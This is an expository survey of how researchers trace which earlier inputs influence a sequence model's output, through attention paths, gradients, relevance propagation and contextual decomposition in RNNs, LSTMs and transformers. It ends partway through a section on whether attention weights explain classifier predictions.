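# Interpretability of temporal information flow: tracing which past inputs influence a model's output through attention and recurrence

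## Direct edges, multi-hop paths and what influence means

A sequence model takes inputs in order and produces outputs that depend on them. Language models, the best-known example, receive text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Research on temporal information flow tries to find which earlier tokens influenced a particular output, how strongly, and by what route through the model. The usual result is an attribution, a score for each earlier token that measures its contribution to the output.

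The route matters because information about a word need not come from that word's position. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses a model that must choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets", where the verb must agree with "key". The model could retrieve the number of "key" from that word's own position when it predicts the verb. It could also have copied this information to the position of "cabinets" some layers earlier and retrieve it from there, in which case a tool that records only the last read would wrongly identify "cabinets" as the source.

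### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network processes tokens one at a time. At step $t$, it updates its recurrent state, a fixed-size vector $h$, by combining the previous state with the current token $x_t$. *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2017) gives the update as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The function $f$ and its learned parameters are the same at every step, and the network computes its output at step $t$ from $h_t$. Token 1 can therefore affect the output at step 100 only through what remains of it in $h_{100}$, after 99 further updates have partly overwritten the state.

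Transformers, the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), have no such single memory. A transformer keeps a separate vector at every position and passes the whole set through a stack of layers. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds its output at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream.

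A layer has two parts. One is a small network, the multilayer perceptron, that works on each position in isolation. The other is attention, which moves content between positions. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head goes through the same steps:

1. At every position $i$, the head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$.
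2. For a reading position $t$, it compares $q_t$ with the key of each position that $t$ may read. A function called softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights $a_{ti}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. It averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

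The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets each position in a text-generating model read only itself and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while values and the output matrix determine the content copied, so an attention weight alone doesn't fully describe a read.

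### From networks to graphs

Recurrent networks and transformers are easier to compare if one draws every intermediate vector as a node and every computation linking two vectors as an arrow. The recurrent network unrolls into a line, with an arrow from each state to the next and another from each token into the state at its own step. The transformer unrolls into a grid, with positions along one side and layers up the other. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) draws this grid with attention arrows from each position that can be read to the position reading it, one level up, and residual arrows that go straight up at the same position.

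A direct edge is one step in which a position reads from another, such as one attention read. A multi-hop path is a chain of two or more such steps through intermediate positions. Residual connections carry content up through the layers at the same position, so they do not count as hops. If token A's content stays unchanged at its own position for ten layers and the last position then reads it once, the path is still direct.

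In a recurrent network with one layer, information from token 1 can reach the state at step 100 only by passing through every state in between. In a transformer, every layer has a direct edge from position 1 to position 100, and information can also pass through any of the positions in between. With 32 layers, roughly $10^{30}$ different sequences of positions lead from token 1 to position 100, without counting heads separately. The graph has far fewer edges than paths. For a 100-token input and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) reports 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, with a separate edge for each head.

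In a pure transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the graph of attention reads limits which inputs can influence a later position. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if no chain of reads leads from a piece of the prompt to a later position, the derivative of the later position with respect to that piece is exactly zero. In practice this rules out very little, because softmax gives every readable position some weight. Measuring how much influence each path carries is more useful, but it first requires deciding how to quantify influence.

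### Three meanings of influence

Influence can mean sensitivity, the rate (or gradient) at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for language models. It takes the matrix $J_t$ of derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to the embedding of token $t$, chooses a direction $v$ that represents some property of the prediction, and defines the token's influence as the length of $v^\top J_t$. If $v$ is the direction for a particular next word, the score measures how much a small change to the embedding of token $t$ could raise or lower that word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. One backward pass yields the scores for all tokens.

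Influence can also mean the effect of removing or replacing an input. The experimenter runs the model with the original token, runs it again with the token changed, and records the difference. This is the most literal sense of the word, but the result depends on the substitute, because a model may react to an odd substitute as well as to the loss of the original. Abnar and Zuidema swapped each token for a symbol that means "unknown word", while Liu and colleagues replaced embeddings with zeros.

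In the remaining sense, influence is a share of the output assigned by a rule. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it in proportion to what each contributed. Many such rules aim to make the shares add up to the output score, or to its difference from some baseline. A large share does not guarantee that removing the input would change the output much.

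*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments whose combined value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total in the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. The ranking reverses although the model is the same. Because the model is linear, removing an investment changes the total by exactly its share, so two of the three meanings agree.

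Neural networks are not linear, so these meanings of influence differ in predictable cases. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient of an output's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, because it contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the output. The measured sensitivity to an input can therefore be almost zero even when that input fully determined a confident answer. In a two-option model that they construct, the gradient is $4.1\times10^{-8}$, yet reversing the input flips the answer. Confident outputs are common in their data, where the open model Qwen3-8B gave one in five outputs a probability above 99%.

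Removal can also miss inputs that the model uses. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both copies score zero. When Xu and colleagues tested prompts with duplicated content, removing one piece at a time separated used from unused pieces with a score of only 54.0 to 68.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A better formula would not fix this entirely. Ancona and colleagues compared five attribution methods, checking whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group. They proved that none of the five methods meets this condition for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. One number per input cannot show that two inputs matter only together, or that each makes the other redundant.

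### Gradient times input and the sum over paths

A gradient on its own measures sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input turns it into an estimate of contribution, as in the investment example. For an output score $S$ and an input number $x_i$, gradient times input is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, which is partly why *ABLE* (2026) uses this method for language models.

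Setting $x_i$ to zero changes the output by $x_i$ times the average derivative between zero and $x_i$. Gradient times input approximates this change by using the derivative at the actual input instead of the average. The two are equal when the output is linear in $x_i$. But suppose the output equals $x_i$ up to 1 and then stays flat. An input of 3 has a derivative of zero, so its score is zero, even though removing it lowers the output by 1.

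Gradients also have a property that makes them central to the study of routes. By the chain rule, if $x$ affects $u$ and $u$ affects $S$, the derivative of $S$ with respect to $x$ is the product of the two step-by-step derivatives. If $x$ also affects $S$ through some other quantity $w$, the two products add. Repeating this over a whole network gives a formula that Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit to Bauer in 1974:

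$$\frac{dS}{dx} = \sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } x \text{ to } S}\ \ \prod_{\text{edges } (j,k) \text{ in } p} \frac{dv_k}{dv_j}$$

Here $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the values at the two ends of an edge. The total derivative is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the derivatives along each path.

Du and colleagues draw such a graph for the function $e^x + (x-y)\,y$, which is simple enough to differentiate by hand. The input $y$ reaches the output along two paths. The path through the bracket $(x-y)$ contributes $-y$ to the derivative with respect to $y$, and the path through the second factor contributes $x-y$. At $x=4$ and $y=2$ these contributions are $-2$ and $+2$, so the total derivative can be zero even when individual paths have strong effects.

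Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, works backwards from the output and merges paths wherever they meet instead of listing them one by one, so the computation grows with the number of edges. Du and colleagues observed that the same procedure still works with a maximum in place of the addition. It then returns the value of the single strongest path, which is $+2$ in the hand calculation. The field is divided between all-path scores, which add up every path from an input to the output, and single-route scores, which rate the input by its strongest path.

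For a recurrent network with one layer, the formula has only one term at the level of whole states. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is the product of the derivatives of all the updates in between. For a transformer, the formula is a sum over very many paths. Elhage and colleagues made these paths explicit in small attention-only models by multiplying out the layers with the attention weights treated as fixed, which gave one term for each end-to-end path.

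### A three-token example

An example with three tokens and two layers shows what the sum does. The tokens are A, B and C, in that order, and the task is to find how much of C's final vector comes from A. The simplified model follows Abnar and Zuidema, who represent a layer as half attention and half residual. A layer adds its attention output to its input, so they start with the matrix $W + I$, where $W$ holds the attention weights and $I$ leaves every position unchanged. They then rescale each row to sum to 1, which gives $0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$.

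In layer 1, B gives 0.9 of its attention to A and 0.1 to itself, while C gives 0.05 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.9 to itself. In layer 2, C gives 0.05 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.05 to itself. A can read only itself. After layer 1, then, half of B's attention to A has gone into B's vector, which makes B's vector 0.45 A and 0.55 B. In layer 2, C takes half of 0.9, or 0.45, from that mixture. Content from A can reach C along three paths:

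| Path from A to C | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays in place, then C reads A | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B reads A, then C reads B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| C reads A, then C keeps it | 0.025 | 0.525 | 0.0131 |

A's total share is 0.241, of which 0.2025, or 84%, came through B, although C never gives A more than 0.05 of its attention. This sum over paths, which Abnar and Zuidema call attention rollout, gives B a share of 0.261 and C itself 0.499. Averaging C's attention over the two layers gives 0.05 to A and 0.475 to B, which makes B look almost ten times as important as A when their shares are nearly equal.

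These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the residual makes up half of each layer. If it made up nine-tenths, A's share would fall to 0.018. With no residual, it would rise to 0.86. The example also exaggerates how much influence passes through intermediaries, at least compared with one measurement in a large model. Xu and colleagues studied prompts from open-source programs, each with slots that the program fills in. On Qwen3-8B, they found that the direct route from a slot to the output carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing the slot's contents.

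More fundamentally, the example holds attention fixed. It treats 0.9 and 0.05 as constants while it traces what happens to A, and in a real transformer they are results of the computation. Changing A changes A's key, and so how strongly B attends to it. It also changes the vector that B carries into layer 2, including B's key there, and so how strongly C attends to B. Xu and colleagues work out what a tiny change at an earlier position $s$ does to the output of one head. Write $\Delta v_s$ for the resulting change in the value vector at $s$, $\Delta r$ for the change in the score that comes from comparing $q_t$ with the key at $s$, and $\bar o_t$ for the weighted average of the value vectors. Their result then amounts to

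$$\Delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\, W_O \left( \Delta v_s + \Delta r \,(v_s - \bar o_t) \right)$$

The term $\Delta v_s$ is the change in the content that position $s$ supplies, and the three-token example keeps only this part. The other term comes from the change in the attention weights. It is larger when the value at $s$ differs more from the average of everything the head is reading, because shifting attention towards $s$ then changes the output more. Both terms are multiplied by $a_{ts}$, so when this weight is small, a tiny change at $s$ has little effect through either term.

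A large change to an input, however, can affect the output even when the input's attention weight is tiny. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives an input a weight of $2.1\times10^{-9}$, which any method based on weights would discard. Reversing the input's content raises the weight almost to 1 and flips the output. They found nothing so extreme in practice. In all 11,746 cases where Qwen3-8B's output did use a slot, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave that slot a weight of 0.01 or more. The construction still shows that a faint weight does not guarantee that a token is irrelevant.

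### Faithfulness and plausibility

A share of 0.241 is a claim about a model, and such claims can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In the example of the key and the cabinets, a heat map that highlights "key" is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, but it is unfaithful if the model's choice of verb depended on "cabinets" instead.

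Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help evaluate faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They argue that checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights carry no information about how the model reached its answers.

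Reasoning processes cannot be compared directly, so researchers on information flow use a narrower definition, in which an attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches the measured effect of changing the model's inputs or internals. Liu and colleagues ran a typical test. They ranked the tokens of each passage by score, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zeros, and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct next word into one figure, where a more negative number is better. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test of long-range comprehension, random rankings scored −0.26, gradient times input scored −1.28, and their own best gradient scores reached −1.32. So on ordinary text, sensitivity finds many of the tokens whose removal matters, despite its failures on confident outputs. Because the test changes only inputs, it cannot show whether a method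 found the right route through the model.

It also has the weaknesses of removal. If a fact appears twice in the input and the test deletes only one copy, an attribution that correctly credits both would look wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness are proxies that rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

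## Recurrent networks: gradients and relevance carried back through time, 1991 to 2019

Researchers first studied the chain of states between an early input and a late output because it made recurrent networks hard to train. Training relies on the same derivatives that measure sensitivity, so if the derivative with respect to an early input is close to zero, the network can hardly learn to use that input. The networks of this period were tiny compared with current language models, and the exact numbers measured on them do not apply to present systems.

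### Why gradients vanish or explode

Let $S$ be an output score at the last step $T$, and let $x_t$ be an input at an earlier step $t$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Each factor in the bracket is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each number in the new state with respect to each number in the old one. There is one factor for each step between the input and the output. If the state is a single number and every factor is 0.9, then 50 steps multiply the gradient by $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. If every factor is 1.1, they multiply it by about 117. Researchers call these two cases vanishing and exploding gradients.

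Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, worked out the product for individual units. The training signal sent back from an output to an earlier unit is again a sum over paths, and each step multiplies a path's contribution by a connection weight and the slope of a unit's activation function. For the logistic function, which was common at the time, this slope never exceeds 0.25, and Hochreiter took 0.22 as a typical value. With that slope and every weight equal to 1, a ten-step path contributes about $2.7\times10^{-7}$.

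A larger network has more paths, but their contributions partly cancel. Each further step multiplies the number of paths by $n$, the number of units. Hochreiter assumed that each path's contribution is as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected size of their sum grows only by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. With 16 units and weights of average size 1, the signal still shrinks by a factor of about $0.22 \times 4 = 0.88$ per step. Hochreiter's networks started training with weights of average size 0.1, which makes the factor 0.09. Large enough weights raise the factor above 1, which makes training unstable.

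### A small gradient with an intact memory

It would be natural to read a vanished gradient as a sign that the network has forgotten the input. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved something close to the opposite. Their simplest case is a single neuron that feeds back into itself, with state $a_t$ and input $u_t$:

$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + u_t$$

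If $w$ is greater than 1, the neuron has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative. A strong early input can push it to either side, and weak later inputs cannot push it back across. The sign of the state therefore stores one bit of information as long as later inputs stay weak.

With $w = 2$ and no later input, the resting values are about $+1.915$ and $-1.915$. Near either one, the derivative of each state with respect to the previous one is about 0.166, so the product over ten steps falls to $1.6\times10^{-8}$. After those ten steps, a neuron that started positive is still at $+1.9$, and one that started negative is still at $-1.9$. The starting state fully determines the result, even though the gradient with respect to it is practically zero.

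Bengio and colleagues showed that this holds for larger networks too. If a network stores information by staying in a region where each update pulls nearby states closer together, the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one tends to zero. The pull protects the memory from noise by erasing the effects of small changes, and those effects are what a gradient measures. Outside such a region, small disturbances grow, so the network can easily lose what it stored.

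The theorem covers only memories that work by settling into a stable pattern. A network that copies a number forward unchanged has a derivative of exactly 1 at every step, so its gradient does not vanish. Such a memory does not correct disturbances, so a separate mechanism has to keep irrelevant inputs out.

### What the forget gate controls

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, comes close to this design. It keeps a cell state $c_t$ alongside $h_t$ and updates the two as follows, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number:

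$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network computes the vector of new content $g_t$, the forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ from the current input and $h_{t-1}$. The gates contain numbers between 0 and 1. The input gate can keep irrelevant inputs out of the memory.

If the gates and the new content are held fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is $f_t$. Over 50 steps, forget gates of 0.99 preserve about 60% of the derivative, while gates of 0.9 preserve about 0.5%, the same 0.005 as above. Because the network sets a separate gate for each number in the cell state at every token, it can keep one piece of information for hundreds of steps and clear another at the end of a sentence. Newer recurrent layers also scale their memory by a decay factor at each step.

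The forget gates control only part of the gradient. An early input also changes $h$, which changes later gates and later content. Weight matrices along these paths can shrink or enlarge the gradient, as in an ordinary recurrent network.

### How far back LSTM language models used words

A gradient can miss a stored memory, so a more direct test is to change the distant words and see whether predictions get worse. Khandelwal, He and colleagues did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), using LSTM language models trained on Wall Street Journal articles and on Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next word a higher probability.

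They first cut off the context at various distances. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value once the model had about 150 tokens of the newspaper text or 250 of Wikipedia. Changing the model's size altered its perplexity but not this range. The range depended more on the kind of word being predicted. For determiners such as "the", the model relied only on the last 10 tokens, while for infrequent words it benefited from more than 200.

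They then shuffled words instead of removing them. Shuffling the words within a 20-token window hurt predictions a lot when the window covered the most recent 20 tokens, and far less when it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing those words with random text made predictions worse. So the model still used distant words but made almost no use of their order.

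The model also seemed to use distant words collectively. Khandelwal and colleagues tested target words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, whereas deleting all the distant context raised it by 12%. For targets that had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting the earlier occurrences had the larger effect, raising perplexity by almost 9%, compared with about 3.5% for deleting the distant context. The model could copy nearby words but used distant ones mostly for information about the topic. Removing distant words one at a time would therefore miss their joint effect.

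These figures are averages over whole datasets, and the models were not trained on shuffled or truncated text, so Khandelwal and colleagues treat the measured losses as upper bounds. LSTMs are not always insensitive to the order of distant words. *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (2018) describes an LSTM that worked out the grammatical structure of sentences. It did better when trained with distant words shuffled than with those words missing, but best with their order intact. Grammatical structure depends on word order in a way that topic does not, so both results can be right.

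### Vanishing saliency

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether gradients could find the important inputs when the experimenters already knew where they were. They measured each input's saliency, the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that input. They generated sequences of random noise, each with 100 steps and 100 numbers per step, then added 1 to a block of numbers in one class of sequences and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other. An LSTM had to tell the two classes apart, which it could do only by using the block.

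They scored the overlap between the saliency map and the input on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested an LSTM modified with what they call input-cell attention. At each step, its cell receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, rather than only the current input as in an ordinary LSTM, so the last step has a direct connection to every earlier input.

| Steps containing the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
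|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The plain LSTM scored zero overlap on both the early and the middle block. With the early block, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had failed to learn the task and the map was correct in not highlighting the block. With the middle block, it was almost always correct, so it must have carried information from the block across at least 30 steps of noise, yet its map showed importance only in the last few steps. The gradient alone therefore could not show whether the network had used an input to decide its answer.

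The overlap figures are crude because the formula compares absolute sizes, which means a map with the right shape but small values also scores badly. Even the best model reached only 0.124. A second experiment, on brain scans, gives firmer evidence because it changed the inputs. Ismail and colleagues trained models to recognise which task a person was performing from recordings that covered the task and then a period of rest. Models trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs that the plain LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from that period.

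Removing that top tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs that ranked highest in the model with input-cell attention lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The plain LSTM had therefore depended more on those inputs than on the ones that ranked highest by its own gradients.

Ismail and colleagues trace the problem to the forget gate. They approximate the gradient by multiplying $f_t$, the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step. This exaggerates the decay, because the output gate and the tanh slope apply only once along the cell state, at the end. Forget gates below 1 still shrink the gradient at each step.

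Input-cell attention is also a new architecture, so its maps explain a different model from the one that produced the puzzling gradients. The modified LSTM was not always the most accurate model. When the block's position varied between sequences, it reached 77.6% accuracy, while an LSTM with a more conventional attention layer over its states reached 100%.

### Relevance propagation

Another approach keeps the network but passes back shares of the output score instead of derivatives. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, lower unit $i$ receives

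$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

This leads to the conservation rule that the relevance of all inputs, plus whatever the constant bias terms $b_j$ absorb, adds up to the output score. Arras and colleagues also tried dividing the biases' share among the units, so that the inputs' relevance alone added up to the score, but the results were slightly worse.

An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, and the formula for sums does not apply to products. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance of such a product to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already had its effect by setting the size of the signal's contribution.

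Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, writes out a complete step. Take a cell with one number, where the old memory is 1, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content 0.6. The new cell state is then $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$. If a relevance of 2.4 arrives at $h_t$, it travels back as follows:

1. The output gate gets nothing, so $c_t$ receives the full 2.4.
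2. The old memory supplied 0.9 of the 1.2 and the new content supplied 0.3. They receive 1.8 and 0.6, and the forget and input gates again get nothing.
3. Suppose that the new content came from a weighted sum in which the current token supplied 0.5 and $h_{t-1}$ supplied 0.2, with no bias. The token then keeps 0.43 and $h_{t-1}$ receives 0.17.
4. $h_{t-1}$ passes its 0.17 on to $c_{t-1}$, which now has 1.97. The same procedure continues from there.

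The token's 0.43 and the earlier memory's 1.97 add up to the original 2.4. Unlike a gradient, relevance does not have to fade with distance. When the one-neuron memory above receives no later input, each state has a single contributor, so the rule returns the entire score to the starting state even though the gradient has dropped to $1.6\times10^{-8}$. Ismail and colleagues used the plain gradient to represent more complex methods of this family, and this example shows why their result may not apply to relevance.

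Conservation keeps the total relevance fixed, but the scores can still go to the wrong tokens. A word that affects the output only by closing a gate receives no relevance for that effect. Scores can also become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute $1$ and $-0.9$, a relevance of 1 is split into 10 and $-9$. Researchers have since adapted the method to transformers, where attention weights multiply content much as gates do.

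Arras and colleagues tested their relevance scores on an LSTM that rated movie reviews. In sentences that the model had classified correctly, they deleted up to five words, starting with those most relevant to the true class. Accuracy fell faster than when they chose words by squared gradients or at random. In misclassified sentences, they started with the least relevant words, and accuracy rose fastest, while squared gradients did worse than random deletion. Part of the advantage comes from the comparison with squared gradients, which have no sign and so cannot separate words that count against a class from words that do not matter. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) later compared a wider set of methods on a toy arithmetic task and on movie reviews in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, and Hao cites their case for relevance propagation as a reason to use it.

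### Contextual decomposition

Relevance propagation gives each word a score but does not show how words combine. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition for this purpose. The analyst chooses a phrase, and the method runs forward through the LSTM while splitting every state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is what the phrase contributes by itself, and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. At the last step, applying the output weights to $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score.

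The gates and the tanh make the split difficult, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms in every possible order and average the change that each term causes. For two terms this gives

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both terms are 1, each receives 0.482, and the two sum to $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. Once the gates are written as sums like this, the method can expand the products in the cell update. Each resulting product goes into $\beta$ if both its gate part and its memory part come from the phrase, and into $\gamma$ if either comes from other words.

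Contextual decomposition thus treats gates differently from relevance propagation. A later word may hold the forget gate open and so preserve the memory of a phrase. Relevance propagation then attributes everything that survives to the phrase, while contextual decomposition counts the later word's part as an interaction.

The main example of contextual decomposition is the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a negative restaurant review. Gradient times input and three other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, whereas contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. These results do not necessarily conflict, since a word that is positive by itself can still push a sentence towards a negative rating.

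For a broader check, Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that assigns each word a fixed weight. On movie reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for their method, 0.72 for the best alternative and at most 0.51 for the rest. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for their method and between 0.34 and 0.56 for the others. This mainly tests plausibility, because the coefficients describe a different model and the LSTM may have used the same words differently.

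### Relevance scores and grammar

Grammar offers a better-defined test, since English speakers know which noun a verb must agree with. Hao gave an LSTM language model sentences cut off just before a verb and recorded whether it preferred the correct singular or plural form. Hao calculated relevance starting from the difference between the two forms' logits, to trace the model's choice between them. Hao then calculated the share of sentences in which the subject had the highest relevance of any word, a measure from Poerner, Schütze and Roth's *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018). Hao ignored the sign of the relevance scores.

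Across the sentence types, the share of cases in which the subject ranked first correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.65. In sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh", the subject ranked first in only 16% of cases and the model chose the right verb form in 69%. Hao concludes that the model succeeded largely by identifying the subject rather than by exploiting accidental patterns in its training data.

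For sentences such as "The farmers smile and swim", the model was 99% accurate, although the subject received the highest score only 25% of the time. The first verb and "and" received high scores. Because "smile" already shows that the second verb must be plural, a low score for the subject doesn't mean the attribution was wrong. The scores for "the" are harder to explain. Even when the input was just "The" and a noun, the noun scored highest in only 65% of cases, although "the" is the same in the singular and the plural. Hao did not remove or replace words to check these scores, so the evidence that they reflect the model's own computation is indirect.

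Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, did run such a check, on an LSTM that summarised news articles. They computed a separate relevance map for each of the first 50 words of a summary and found the maps almost identical, even for unrelated words. They then averaged the maps and deleted the 7% of input words with the highest relevance. For one article, this turned the summary into a repeated placeholder, while deleting the 7% with the lowest relevance left it readable. For another article, the choice between the two deletions mattered much less, and the appearance of the maps had not indicated which would pass the check.

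The summariser also had an attention mechanism. Its weights changed drastically from one output word to the next, while the relevance maps stayed nearly the same. When Tuckey and colleagues removed the relevance that flowed back through attention, the maps hardly changed. They suspect that most of the information reached the output through the recurrent state. If so, the attention weights were a misleading guide to what the model used.

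## Attention weights as explanations: the claim and its tests, from 2014

Attention was introduced to overcome the limits of a fixed-size recurrent state. Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one vector and generated the translation from it, so their quality fell sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector for each source word. For each output word, their system computes attention weights by comparing these vectors with the current state of the network that writes the translation, then gives that network the weighted average of the vectors. On an English-to-French test, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

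The weights also looked meaningful. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it aligned "zone" with "Area" and then moved backwards through the English phrase one word at a time. For the "l'" in "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues took the weights to show which source positions were more important for each output word. Researchers soon interpreted the attention weights of text classifiers in the same way.

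### Why attention might explain a classifier

The case is strongest for a simple classifier, the kind of model at the centre of the later debate. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads the text once forwards and once backwards and produces a state $h_i$ at each position. One attention layer averages the states, and an output layer with weights $w$ turns the average into a score:

$$s = w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot h_i)$$

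The score is exactly a sum with one term per position, each multiplied by that position's attention weight, so a state with a weight of zero contributes nothing. The model computes these weights while producing its output, whereas gradients and relevance scores come from a separate calculation afterwards.

Concluding that the most attended word mattered most requires two more assumptions. The first is that the factor $w \cdot h_i$ does not vary so much between words that it outweighs the attention weight, an assumption whose weakness later work on value vectors examined. The second is that $h_i$ represents word $i$.

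### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions. They trained models to classify movie reviews, news, tweets about drug reactions and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

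For each test text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient size, and by leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the gradient comparison with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before attention combines them. The table gives mean correlations, with a range where the averages differ between classes.

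| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (movie reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
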